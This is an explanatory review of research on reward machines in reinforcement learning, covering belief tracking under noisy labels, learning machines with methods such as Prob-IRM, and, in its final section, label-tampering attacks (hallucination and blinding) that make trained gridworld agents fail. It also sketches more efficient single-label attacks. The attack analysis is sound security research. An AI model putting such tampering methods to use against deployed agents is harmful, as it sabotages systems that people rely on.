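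An agent can also use the prior to detect impossible labels. In GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape. Parac, Ardon and colleagues give an example in which the task is to reach a red object. The detector finds 90% of true propositions and falsely reports 5% of the others. If it reports "red" but no shape, the belief that the task is unfinished stays at 94%. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief that the task is complete rises to 84%. Naive would treat the task as complete in both cases.

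In their GeoGrid experiment with randomly flipped labels, they also compared the three methods on the six-object task and the task of visiting three colours while avoiding triangles.

| Task | Flip probability | Naive | Independent belief updating | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six objects | 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Six objects | 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Six objects | 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
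| Six objects | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Three colours, no triangles | 0 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Three colours, no triangles | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Three colours, no triangles | 2% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Three colours, no triangles | 5% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

These flips are independent of each other, so repeated mistakes cannot explain why independent updating failed completely on the six objects. Parac, Ardon and colleagues blame its flat prior. If an agent assumes that "red" is as likely to be true as false, and the flip probability is 2%, every report of "not red" still leaves a 2% chance of red. Over 47 steps, the average length of the recorded episodes, the chance that red was true at least once grows to 1 − 0.98⁴⁷ ≈ 61%. "Red" is actually true only 5.5% of the time, and using that figure as the prior cuts the chance per step to about 0.12% and the total to about 5%.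 A belief over machine states can therefore do worse than no belief if its prior is poor. The same happened on the robot task of opening the drawer and the window, where independent updating succeeded in 49% of episodes, ten points below Naive. Part of RM-VLM's large lead on that task came from extra machine states for the locks, which the other two methods did not have.

This approach doesn't require training a predictor for each machine. A language model can write the prior from a description of the environment, and its version matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs. The agent still needs the detector's error rates, but the same rates can be used for every task, and moderate errors in them may do little harm. On the six-object task with 2% flips, assuming half the true rate left success at 0.79, and assuming twice the rate lowered it only to 0.77. But with 5% flips, assuming twice the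 rate reduced success from 0.52 to zero, because the belief became too spread out for the agent to learn from.

RM-VLM does not solve the coffee sensor problem. It still treats the detector's errors at different steps as independent. If a proposition has the same prior in every machine state, RM-VLM's formula reduces to independent updating, so three detections at (3, 6) would again give 65%, 88% and 96%. The prior helps only if something else contradicts the mistake, such as a missing shape or a drawer that is still locked.

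## Can the reward machine itself be learned from unreliable labels?

The agents in the previous section knew the reward machine's rules and only had to estimate its state. Often nobody has written the rules down, and the agent has to learn them from the labels and rewards it records during training. This works well on small tasks when the labels are correct. If some labels may be wrong, the agent also has to decide whether a surprising episode comes from a gap in its rules or a mistake by the detector.

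### Learning from correct labels

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that alternates between learning a policy and learning a reward machine. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and trains with it, using counterfactual updates. After each episode, the algorithm runs the guessed machine on the recorded labels and compares its output with the rewards the agent received. If they differ, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample, searches for the smallest machine that agrees with every stored counterexample, resets the Q-values and trains the agent again.

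Suppose the first guess in the coffee task is a machine with one state that always gives 0.

1. The agent enters the office without coffee and receives 0. The guess was right, so nothing changes.
2. The agent happens to deliver coffee and receives 1. This is a counterexample. The smallest machine that agrees with it still has one state, and gives 1 for every office label.
3. The agent enters the office without coffee again and receives 0. The office label must now give 1 after coffee and 0 otherwise. No machine with one state can do that, so the algorithm finds one with two.

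To find the smallest machine, the algorithm looks for one with a single state, then two, and so on. At each size, it writes the requirements as a logical formula and runs a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. The problem is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow as machines grow.

Requiring the smallest machine stops the algorithm from memorising each episode. Xu and colleagues prove that the agent then converges to an optimal policy, provided the episodes are long enough. In one experiment, a car had to cross a residential area under right-of-way rules that required it to stop for exactly one time step at junctions on ordinary roads and never to stop on priority roads. Their agent learned this within 100,000 steps. Two agents that did not learn a machine were still getting almost no reward after as many as two million.

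### How one wrong label breaks the search

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe an office with two rows of five squares. The coffee machine is on the second square of the top row. The bottom row has obstacles on its second and third squares and the office on its fourth. The agent earns 1 for delivering coffee, but nothing if it has stepped on an obstacle. The detector makes one mistake, which is to report an obstacle on the fourth square of the top row, where there is none. The agent can then take two routes from the coffee machine that look the same:

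| Route from the coffee machine | Labels, starting with the coffee | True reward at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, down | {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 1 |
| Right, down, right | {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |

A simple reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same labels, so no machine of any size can agree with both episodes. A search that requires agreement with both would try larger and larger machines without finding one.

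Some labelling mistakes are harmless. In another example from Verginis and colleagues, the agent may bring either coffee or water, and the detector labels the water as coffee. A machine that rewards "coffee, then office" still gives the right reward every time.

Random errors can produce the same contradiction. If the detector misses the coffee during a successful delivery, the labels may match those of an earlier trip without coffee. In longer episodes, the labels will usually differ, so some machine may fit every episode. But it would have to encode the detector's errors as rules of the task, making it large and of little use for predicting the next episode.

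### Noise in the rewards instead of the labels

A similar contradiction arises if the labels are correct but the rewards vary. In the mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a delivery of platinum may earn 0.95 on one occasion and 1 on another, although the labels are identical. The paper's solution is to attach a probability distribution to each transition instead of a single reward. The learner knows in advance the largest possible deviation ε from the mean, and accepts a machine if every recorded reward r is within that distance of the transition's mean μ:

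|r − μ| ≤ ε

The search for the smallest machine then proceeds much as before, and the learner refines its estimates of the means as it receives more rewards. If a new reward falls outside the range, the learner first tries to adjust the means and searches for a new structure only if that fails.

In the experiments, this method learned an optimal policy for both a mining task and a farming task. Xu and colleagues' method ran out of time on both because it kept searching for larger machines to explain the noise. A third approach replayed each counterexample several times and averaged the rewards. It was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same sequence of events rarely repeats.

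This tolerance works because a noisy reward is still close to the correct one. The error from a wrong label isn't limited in this way, because the label can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode, so a learner with noisy labels needs a way to discount whole episodes.

### Prob-IRM: letting the learner ignore some examples

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from unreliable labels. It is the method from the previous section that computes rewards from a belief over machine states. In the journal version of October 2026, Parać and colleagues extended it by replacing tables of Q-values with neural networks.

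The method depends on some strong assumptions. One is that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor's reading, which would be false if a dirty lens confused several detectors at once. Another is that the agent knows for certain when and how each episode ended, which gives the learner something to check the labels against. The rewards are also fixed in advance at 1 for success, −1 for unrecoverable failure and 0 otherwise, so the learner has to find only the machine's states and transitions.

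The sensors give a probability for each proposition at each step. Prob-IRM turns these into ordinary traces by randomly setting each proposition to true or false according to its probability. It samples ten traces per episode, then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats from each. Suppose an episode has five steps. The probability of coffee is 90% on the second and third, the probability of the office is 90% on the fifth, and all the others are 1%. About 86% of the samples will then reduce to {coffee}, {office}. The rest will lack one of the events or contain a false one.

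**Weighing the examples.** Each sampled trace becomes an example, marked as a success, a failure or an unfinished episode. Parac and colleagues pass the examples to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules. Every example has a penalty, and ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the rules + penalties of all the examples the machine gets wrong

Identical samples add up to one example with a larger penalty, so ignoring a trace that appears often is penalised more than ignoring one that appears once. The penalties also compensate for how common each outcome is. An untrained agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee, and without this correction the first machines captured only the rule about decorations.

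This scoring can discard a valid rule. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the agent may visit either A or B. Suppose the penalties total 10 and each transition adds 6 to a machine's score, which ILASP minimises. A machine with both transitions scores 12. A machine with only the more common one scores at most 11, made up of 6 for the transition and at most 5 in penalties, so ILASP always selects it. If the agent then visits the other place more often, ILASP switches to a machine that accepts only that place, and in principle it could alternate forever. In practice this is unlikely, because the number of new episodes needed for each switch grows exponentially, reaching about 500 million for the hundredth switch.

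A related problem is that a trained agent keeps taking the same good route, so valid but rare traces begin to look like noise. Prob-IRM therefore also generates examples from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the usual weight. This made learning much faster on a task with four steps.

**Deciding when to relearn.** With noisy labels, a single disagreement does not prove that the machine is wrong. Prob-IRM instead compares the agent's final belief with the known outcome of the episode, using the cross-entropy:

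error = −ln(probability the agent gave to the true outcome)

If the agent delivers the coffee, a 65% belief that the task is complete gives an error of 0.43, and a 10% belief gives an error of 2.3. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since it last learned one exceeds 0.6, which is equivalent to a belief of about 55% in the true outcome. It also waits for a minimum number of episodes and keeps the old machine unless the new one has a better score. With these safeguards, thresholds from 0 to 2 gave similar results. A new machine makes the old policy obsolete, so the agent starts learning its policy again.

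**Shaping the reward.** Prob-IRM gives each machine state a potential equal to the number of states minus the shortest distance to success. Since the agent does not know the state, it uses the average potential under its belief b:

Φ̃(b) = Σᵤ b(u) Φ(u)

This average replaces Φ in the shaping formula from the second section. In the coffee machine that Parac and colleagues use, a label with both coffee and office completes the task at once, so u₀ and u₁ are both one transition from success. Each has a potential of 3, and success has 4. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes from certainty about u₀ to an even split between u₁ and success receives 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. An agent gets no bonus for moving from u₀ to u₁, the step where it picks up the coffee.

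### What "sensor confidence" means

Parać and colleagues tested Prob-IRM at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. As they explain in the 2024 version, confidence is the probability that a reported event is real, so it can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy. If two squares out of 108 have coffee, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time to have a confidence of 0.8. The sensor from earlier sections, which is 99% accurate, has a confidence of only 0.65.

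The 99.5% figure also applies to squares with coffee, so the sensor misses a coffee machine only about once in 200 visits. These experiments therefore provide much more evidence about false detections than about missed ones.

### Results in the office and in water world

The office experiments used five sets of ten random maps. The water world had twelve moving balls in six colours, and the agent had to touch certain colours in order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where the coffee and mail sensors were both noisy.

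Parac and colleagues used three agents for comparison. The first had a correct, handcrafted machine and kept a belief based on the same noisy labels. The second, ISA, learned a machine as if every label were correct. The third had no machine and used a recurrent neural network as memory. The table summarises the reported learning curves.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA, which ignores noise | Recurrent network |
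|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Matches the handcrafted machine at every confidence, but learns more slowly | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Never succeeds consistently |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Comparable to the handcrafted machine at every confidence | Good at 1.0, even worse with noise than on coffee | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, declines at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, fails with noise | Fails |
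| Red, green, blue | Close to the handcrafted machine at every confidence | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches the handcrafted machine | Worse with noise | Succeeds, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Succeeds at every confidence | Fails even at 1.0 | Makes no progress |

ISA failed on the last task because the new training set-up gave it many counterexamples at once and the search ran out of time, not because of noise. ISA also tracked its machine state without a belief, so the comparison does not show how much of Prob-IRM's advantage came from learning a better machine and how much from tracking its state better.

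Parac and colleagues set the confidence to 0.8 and asked agents to visit increasingly long sequences of locations. Performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The learner needs some error-free examples of success to find the right machine, and these become exponentially rarer as the number of events grows.

Heavy noise also slows the search. ILASP used less than 0.01% of the training time on the coffee task, but on the A-to-D task at a confidence of 0.8 it used 27% on average and 75% in the worst run. In the 2024 version, training did not finish within 24 hours when the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy at a confidence of 0.5. Parać and colleagues put the practical lower limit on confidence for that set-up at about 0.75.

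### When the learned machine was better

In the journal version, Parac and colleagues repeated the test with all three sensors noisy. Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handcrafted machine, although they had expected the handcrafted machine to set the upper limit on performance.

They attribute this to the handcrafted machine's direct transition from u₀ to success. At every step, the agent assigns a small probability to coffee and the office both being present, even on a bare square, so some of its belief moves to "task complete". This adds up over a long episode, and the program ends the episode once the belief in success or failure reaches 50%. This belief built up more slowly with the learned machine, which suited the noisy sensors better, although the handcrafted machine described the task correctly. Choosing between the machines by the task description alone would have given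 this agent the worse one.

The linear classifiers from the previous section were a harder test. Parac and colleagues trained them on 1,000 random episodes and measured each one's F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are true with the share of true events it detects, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average scores were 0.95 for mail, 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these classifiers, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse on the coffee task than the agent with the handcrafted machine, which itself fell short of its best performance. So on this short task, most of the loss came from the poor detectors rather than from having to learn the machine.

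A learned machine can also leave out an essential step. Suppose the only way into the office is through the room with the coffee machine. Every successful trace then contains coffee before the office, so a machine that checks only for the office is consistent with all of them. ILASP selects that machine because it is shorter. Xu and colleagues' method has the same weakness, even with perfect labels. If someone later opened a second door to the office, the machine would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

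### Learning the labels as well as the machine

Verginis and colleagues, unlike Prob-IRM, try to improve the detectors. Their agent builds a map that stores, for every square and every proposition, the probability that the proposition is true there, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each sensor reading. The agent then labels each square with the propositions that are at least 50% likely, and learns a reward machine from those labels with Xu and colleagues' method. When the map has changed enough, the algorithm discards the machine, the stored counterexamples and the Q-values, and starts again with the new labels.

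This avoids the repeated-detection problem from the previous section, because several readings on one square count as evidence about a single fact. The map soon becomes accurate if the errors are independent, but if the sensor keeps making the same mistake, the agent becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

The agent has to know how its sensors behave, but the sensors don't have to be accurate. On an office map, the agent took a median of 776,000 steps to learn the task with a perfect sensor, and the same number with a sensor that was always wrong, because it knew to reverse the readings. A sensor is useless if it responds the same way whether or not the event is present.

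Verginis and colleagues also tested the method on 75 floor plans of real houses, where the agent had to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. With four different sensor models, the method found a suitable machine in every house, and the median training time was between 40,100 and 48,900 steps. When the agent started with a random map and never updated it, the median was 189,900 steps, excluding 12 houses where the search for a machine took too long. On a harder task, the agent without updates never found a machine. With updates, the map typically settled after about 500 steps, so most of the training time went into learning the policy.

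The agent is proven to converge to an optimal policy if the labels are eventually correct on every square and each episode lasts at least 2^(|S|+1) × (|U| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| and |U| are the numbers of environment states and machine states. For the office with ten squares and a machine with four states, this is 10,239 steps. For an office with 108 squares it is more than 10³³, but the experiments on a map of that size allowed only 2,000, so the proof does not cover their good results. The method also needs a fixed world with few enough places for the agent to visit them repeatedly. Water world has no fixed map to learn because the coloured balls keep moving.

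### Learning without any labels

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that uses no detectors and receives neither labels nor rewards. It infers both the reward machine and the labelling function from knowledge of how the environment works and how an expert behaves.

The inference relies on differences in the expert's behaviour. If the expert reaches the same square by two different paths and then acts differently, it must be at a different stage of the task, so the two paths must lead to different machine states. Each such pair of paths gives one constraint. A SAT solver searches for a grouping of the squares into labels, and a machine over those labels, that together satisfy all the constraints.

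On a grid of 16 squares, the program recovered the machine and the labels for two tasks. In one, a robot carried goods between two places while avoiding a danger zone, and in the other it patrolled four rooms in order. The program can identify which squares share a label, but not what the label means. For the patrol task it returned 36 solutions that differed only in the names of the states and labels, so a person would still have to work out which label meant "room B".

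The number of constraints grows very quickly. With paths of up to nine steps, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs, taking up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduced the number by starting with shorter paths and then checking only the pairs on which the remaining candidate machines were most evenly divided. This method needed about 292,000 pairs and took half as long, even with paths of up to 13 steps.

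The program currently needs the expert's exact action probabilities after every path, while a real observer would have to estimate them from a limited number of demonstrations. It also learns only the distinctions that affect the expert's behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, the group's earlier work with known labels, includes a case where one sequence of events is more desirable than another, but the agent acts at random after both, so its behaviour doesn't show which sequence was better.

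## Can an attacker defeat a trained agent by altering its labels?

Unlike a faulty detector, an attacker can choose which labels to change and when. Lorenzo Nodari studied this threat in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Brescia. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* was, to Nodari's knowledge, the first security analysis of reward machines. Some of the attacks made well-trained agents fail in every episode, while others had no effect. Much of the difference came from the structure of the reward machines.

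### What the attacker wants and can reach

Nodari wanted attacks that would be practical in many settings, so the attacker in the thesis has little access and aims only to make the agent fail, which security researchers call denial of service. Steering the agent towards particular behaviour would usually require knowledge of how it works. Tests of denial of service also show how well an agent copes with ordinary noise.

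The attacker can reach the agent only after training. Organisations tend to train agents on isolated, well-protected systems, and a deployed agent is easier to reach. The attacker also knows as little as possible about the agent's policy and reward machine.

These assumptions leave the attacker few targets. Changing the rewards would achieve nothing, because a trained agent no longer learns from them. The attacker also cannot reach the machine's states and transitions, which are part of the agent's internals. The labels drive every transition and are more exposed, because the labelling function may run as a separate program, especially if it uses a large vision model. It may run on a server that receives the agent's observations over a network and sends labels back. An attacker who intercepts that connection can alter the labels without breaking into the agent or the labelling function.

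### Hallucination and blinding attacks

Nodari defines an attack as a function that takes the time step t and the correct label σ, and returns the label that the agent will receive. In a hallucination attack, this can be any set of propositions:

τ : ℕ × 2^P → 2^P

A blinding attack has the same form, but it can only remove events:

τ(t, σ) ⊆ σ for every t and σ

Every blinding attack is also a hallucination attack. If there are eight propositions and the correct label contains two of them, a hallucination attack can produce any of 256 labels, while a blinding attack can produce only four. Both counts include the unchanged label.

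In the cookie task from the second section, a hallucination attack could add a label for a button press that never happened. The agent would then search for a cookie that doesn't exist. A blinding attack could hide a real button press, so the agent wouldn't know there was a cookie to find.

Nodari considered hallucination attacks more powerful but much harder to plan. The attacker has to know which false event would cause a transition from the current machine state, and which sequence of false transitions would do the most damage. If the machine contains a loop, there are infinitely many sequences to compare. The thesis therefore tests hallucination only in a random form and concentrates on blinding.

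A blinding attack can cause a wrong transition in some machines, because the absence of an event can be informative. Nodari says that such an attack can only stop transitions from happening, but Nodari's version of the cookie task is a counterexample. The cookie is in room 0 or room 2, and each label contains the number of the agent's current room. If the agent is looking for the cookie and the label is {2, cookie}, the machine moves to the state for "cookie in room 2". If the label is just {2}, the cookie must be in room 0, and the machine moves to the state for "cookie in room 0". An attacker can therefore send the machine to the wrong state by removing "cookie" from {2, cookie}.

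### Three gridworlds

Nodari used the three partially observable tasks from the second section. They share a map in which a hallway (numbered 1) connects rooms 0, 2 and 3. The agent sees only the room it is in.

- **Cookie World** is the cookie task, with the button in room 3 and the cookie in room 0 or room 2.
- **Keys World** has a goal in room 3 behind two locked doors. Two identical keys lie in rooms 0 and 2, either one in each or both in the same room. The agent can carry only one at a time, and the machine uses eight states to track where the remaining keys are.
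- **Symbol World** displays an instruction in room 3, which consists of one of three symbols and a direction: room 0, room 2 or either. The agent must then collect that symbol in a permitted room. The machine has a separate state for each of the nine possible instructions, and the episode ends as soon as the agent collects any symbol.

The agents had correct, handwritten reward machines and learned with a neural-network version of QRM. In each environment, Nodari trained ten agents without reward shaping and ten with it. The shaping used the machine-based potential from the second section but reversed its sign, so that Φ = v. Nodari then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps. Every move in these tests had a 10% chance of a random outcome. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in every episode, taking an average of 35.8 steps in Cookie World, 65.0 in Keys World and 18.6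 in Symbol World.

Keys World was too hard for most of the unshaped agents. Many had learned to walk into a wall in some squares of the hallway. Random exploratory moves freed them during training, but in the tests they succeeded only about 30% of the time. One agent had learned an optimal policy, and Nodari discarded the other nine, so every result for unshaped agents in Keys World comes from that one agent.

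### Altering labels at random

The simplest attacker alters each label with a fixed probability and needs no knowledge of the agent. In random blinding, the attacker replaces the label with a randomly chosen smaller part of it, which may be empty.

Random hallucination was milder than the formal definition allows. Nodari and Cerutti describe the procedure in their companion paper, whose results for Cookie World and Symbol World match those in the thesis. The procedure changes only one event in the label, replacing it with a random proposition or removing it if the random choice is the same event.

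The table gives the failure rates of the unshaped agents.

| Environment | Hallucination, 10% of labels | Hallucination, 50% of labels | Blinding, 10% of labels | Blinding, 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 15.8% | 54.8% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Keys World (one agent) | 18.5% | 80.9% | 10.3% | 59.1% |
| Symbol World | 0.7% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |

Agents also took longer when they succeeded. With hallucination at 50%, the average rose from 35.8 to 45.0 steps in Cookie World and from 65.0 to 112.6 in Keys World.

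**Cookie World.** Blinding does little harm here because a hidden button press is easy to repeat. The failures that remain fit the problem described above, in which a room with a cookie produces the label of an empty room. Suppose the attacker alters half of the labels, and the agent has pressed the button and enters room 2. If the cookie is there, the correct label is {2, cookie}. The agent receives it intact with a probability of 1/2, and otherwise receives {}, {2} or {cookie}, each with a probability of 1/6. The label {2} sends the machine to the wrong state. The labels {} and {cookie} cause no transition, so the machine waits for the next label. The probability that the machine goes to the wrong state before it receives a correct label is

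(1/6) / (1/6 + 1/2) = 1/4

This can happen only if the first room the agent enters contains the cookie, which is true half the time, so the agent should fail in about 12.5% of episodes. The measured failure rate was 11.7%. The same calculation with 10% of labels altered gives 1.8%, and the measured rate was 1.5%.

Hallucination can also mislead the agent before it reaches a room. When the random swap alters the hallway label {1}, it produces {0} or {2} a quarter of the time. If the agent is looking for the cookie, the reward machine then changes state as though the agent had found that room empty. The swap can also falsely indicate a button press, so the agent leaves room 3 before there is any cookie.

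The Keys World task takes longer and depends on more transitions, so an attacker has more labels to alter. If a room contains one key and the attacker removes "key" from its label, the reward machine moves to the state for "both keys in the other room". Keys World has no event that starts a new search, as pressing the button again does in Cookie World.

**Symbol World.** Blinding cannot turn one instruction into another. It can only leave an incomplete instruction, which causes no transition, and the agent can read the instruction again on its next step in the room. Hallucination can produce a false instruction, but a random swap rarely does. The label contains three events, which are the room, the symbol and the direction, and there are 13 propositions in total. To create a different valid instruction, the swap has to pick the symbol or the direction and replace it with one of the two alternatives:

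2/3 × 2/13 = 4/39 ≈ 10%

When half of the labels are altered, each reading of the instruction has a 50% chance of being correct and about a 5% chance of being a false instruction. A false instruction therefore comes before the correct one in roughly 9% of episodes. About a quarter of these do no harm, as when "either room" becomes "room 0". This leaves a failure rate of 7%, which is what Nodari measured.

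The low failure rate in Symbol World therefore shows only that random changes seldom produce the specific label errors that cause failure. An attacker who could recognise the first instruction label and swap its symbol would make the machine commit to the wrong goal by altering just one of about 19 labels in an episode. Neither the thesis nor the companion paper tests this attack.

### Hiding one chosen label

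Event-based blinding is more selective. The attacker first watches the labels without changing them, then chooses a target to hide. Under Nodari's selection rule, the attacker prefers labels that appear in many episodes, then labels that appear early, then rare ones. The attacker either replaces a complete label with an empty one or removes a single proposition from any label that contains it, depending on the version of the attack.

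The attacker also needs a rule for when to hide the target. One option is to hide it every time it appears. Another is to hide it only during its first unbroken run, such as the steps the agent spends in a room before leaving it for the first time. Under a third option, which the table leaves out, each run has a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of starting the attack, which ends when that run ends.

| Environment | Timing | Labels altered, unshaped | Failures, unshaped | Labels altered, shaped | Failures, shaped |
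|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | Every time | 88.9% | 80.0% | 58.4% | 20.5% |
| Cookie World | First run | 73.6% | 70.0% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys World | Every time | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 95.2% |
| Keys World | First run | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Symbol World | Every time | 98.9% | 70.1% | 98.3% | 47.4% |
| Symbol World | First run | 53.7% | 39.5% | 22.9% | 0% |

The two versions of the attack gave identical results. Nodari infers that both had selected an empty room's label, which contains only the room's number. In Keys World, that room must have been the hallway, where every episode starts. The attacker altered all 500 labels, so the unshaped agent must never have left the hallway.

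In Cookie World, the average failure rates across ten agents were exactly 80.00% and 70.00%. This suggests that eight agents in the first case and seven in the second failed in every episode, while the others never failed. The result may therefore depend on quirks of individual agents, and ten agents are a much smaller sample than 10,000 episodes.

It is also unclear why hiding the hallway label would trap an agent, since none of the transitions that Nodari describes depends on that label. An agent that has just started stays in the initial machine state whether the label is {1} or {}. That state is correct, so the agent should walk to the next room as usual. One possible explanation is that the policy networks also received the labels as input. An empty label would then have been an unfamiliar input, and the networks might have responded badly to it even though the machine state was correct.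 In that case, these failures would be evidence of a weakness in the networks, not in the reward machines.

### Why the tampering rate can mislead

Nodari concludes that the amount of tampering is the main obstacle to using these attacks in practice, because a victim would probably notice if most of its labels were altered. But much of that tampering results from the attack's success. A trapped agent produces the hallway label at every step until time runs out, and the attacker hides it each time, so a tampering rate of 100% doesn't mean that the attacker had to alter every label to make the agent fail. Hiding the first run doesn't show how much tampering the attack needs either, because a trapped agent's first run never ends. To measure that, Nodari would have had to stop the attack after a fixed number of steps.

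The same problem affects the score that Nodari uses to compare attacks. For a failure rate f and a tampering rate r, it is

impact = 0.5√f / (r + 0.5)

The trap in Keys World has f = 1 and r = 1, which gives a score of 0.33. Random hallucination at 50% scores 0.45 on the same agent, although the agent still succeeded in 19% of episodes. Nodari set the constant 0.5 by assuming that an attacker who alters 20% of labels has a 50% chance of detection, and calls this assumption arbitrary. No experiment tested whether anyone could detect the attacks.

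The results also cast doubt on the preference for early targets, which is based on the idea that an early error has more time to do damage. Against the shaped agents in Keys World, hiding the first run of the target caused no failures. The agents failed in 6% of episodes when each run had a 50% chance of starting the attack, and in 17% when the chance was 30% and the attack tended to start later.

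### Hiding one chosen transition

In edge-based blinding, the attacker chooses one transition, or edge, and hides a label only if it would trigger that transition. This avoids wasting effort on labels that make no difference, but the attacker also has to know the agent's current machine state.

| Environment | Timing | Labels altered, unshaped | Failures, unshaped | Labels altered, shaped | Failures, shaped |
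|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | Every time | 73.4% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Cookie World | First run | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Keys World | Every time | 63.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 57.3% |
| Keys World | First run | 0.19% | 66.4% | 0.82% | 4.3% |
| Symbol World | Every time | 73.2% | 11.6% | 76.9% | 11.5% |
| Symbol World | First run | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

In Cookie World, the attacker hid the button press. Hiding it once had no lasting effect, since the agent could step away and press the button again. When the attacker hid every press, the machine never left its initial state, so the task was impossible.

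An attacker could make better use of a single alteration than hiding the button press by waiting until the agent enters the room with the cookie and then removing "cookie" from the label. This would send the machine to the wrong state. The attacker could do this whenever the agent tries the right room first. Judging by the calculation for random blinding, the attack would make the agent fail in about half of all episodes while altering one label in each. The thesis does not include such an attack because edge-based blinding aims only to prevent transitions.

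In Symbol World, each transition out of the initial state belongs to one of the nine instructions. An attacker who blocks only one of these transitions affects about one episode in nine, or 11.1%, which is close to the measured rates of 11.6% and 11.5%.

The same limit does not explain the results of all the blinding attacks in Symbol World, although Nodari suggests that it does. It does not apply to event-based blinding, because the agent passes through the hallway whatever the instruction is, and that attack made 70% of episodes fail, far more than one in nine. Random blinding isn't confined to one instruction either. It caused no failures among the unshaped agents because they could read the instruction again.

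**Keys World.** The most striking figure in the thesis is the failure rate of 66.4% with only 0.19% of labels altered. When each run had a 30% chance of starting the attack, the agent failed just as often with 0.13% altered. A failed episode lasts 500 steps, so one altered label is 0.2% of it. If the attacker altered one label in each failed episode and none in the others, the average would be

0.664 × 0.2% ≈ 0.13%

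The figures are therefore consistent with an attack that can defeat the agent by removing a single label. By comparison, randomly blinding 1% of labels, which alters about two labels in every three episodes of normal length, made the same agent fail only 0.8% of the time.

This result warrants caution because it comes from the one unshaped agent that learned the task, and because the failure rate barely responds to changes in the attack. Nodari tested eight versions that limited the attack to a single run of the target, four of them using a variant that blocks every transition into a chosen machine state. All eight produced a failure rate of exactly 66.40%, although over 1,000 episodes chance should make the number of failures vary by about 15 from one test to the next. The rate should also fall when the attack is less likely to start, as it did for the shaped agents. They failed in 4.3%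 of episodes when the attacker always hid the first run, and in 2.3%, 2.0% and 1.5% when the chance of starting was 50%, 40% and 30%. If the unshaped agent fails equally often however likely the attack is to start, it is hard to be sure that the attack caused the failures.

### Did reward shaping make the agents more robust?

Nodari reports that shaping made agents much more robust to some of the attacks. The agents receive the extra rewards from shaping only during training, so any benefit must come from the policies they learned.

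Shaping made almost no difference to failures under random tampering. With hallucination at 50%, shaped agents failed in 51% of episodes in Cookie World, 79% in Keys World and 7% in Symbol World, compared with 55%, 81% and 7% for unshaped agents. The calculations for Cookie World and Symbol World suggest that failures there happen because a wrong label sends the machine to the wrong state, which a better policy cannot prevent. Shaped agents did finish faster when they succeeded. In Cookie World, they needed 37.2 steps on average, compared with 45.0 for unshaped agents.

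The best evidence that shaping helps comes from event-based blinding in Cookie World and Symbol World, where Nodari compared ten shaped agents with ten unshaped ones that performed equally well without an attack. When the attacker hid the target every time, shaping reduced failures from 80% to 21% in Cookie World and from 70% to 47% in Symbol World. When the attacker hid only the first run, shaping almost eliminated failures. Nodari suggests that shaping may shorten the time in which an attack can take effect, but did not test this. Alternatively, the unshaped agents may have failed because their networks reacted badly to an empty label, which the shaped agents' networks may have handled better.

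The reductions in Keys World are less reliable because they come from comparing ten shaped agents with one unshaped agent. They include the largest reduction overall, from 100% to 0%, which occurred when event-based blinding hid only the first run. The fall from 66% to 4% under edge-based blinding also depends on the doubtful 66.4% figure.

One of the results that Nodari counts as greater robustness does not support the claim. When the attacker hid every button press in Cookie World, both kinds of agent failed in all episodes. The attacker altered 93% of the shaped agents' labels and 73% of the unshaped agents', which Nodari takes to mean that shaped agents were harder to defeat. However, the attacker alters a label each time the agent presses the button, so the shaped agents may simply have pressed it more often.

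### Attacks since the thesis

No later study seems to have tested deliberate attacks on a reward machine's labels. Nodari's doctoral project, *Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning to Adversarial Scenarios*, is about such attacks, according to its University of Brescia page. The code for the thesis is public on GitHub under the name lorenzonodari, which could help other researchers check the Keys World result with more agents. Parac and colleagues, including Nodari and Cerutti, cite the thesis as evidence that wrong labels make agents skip subtasks or pursue the wrong objective, but their own experiments use noise rather than an attacker.

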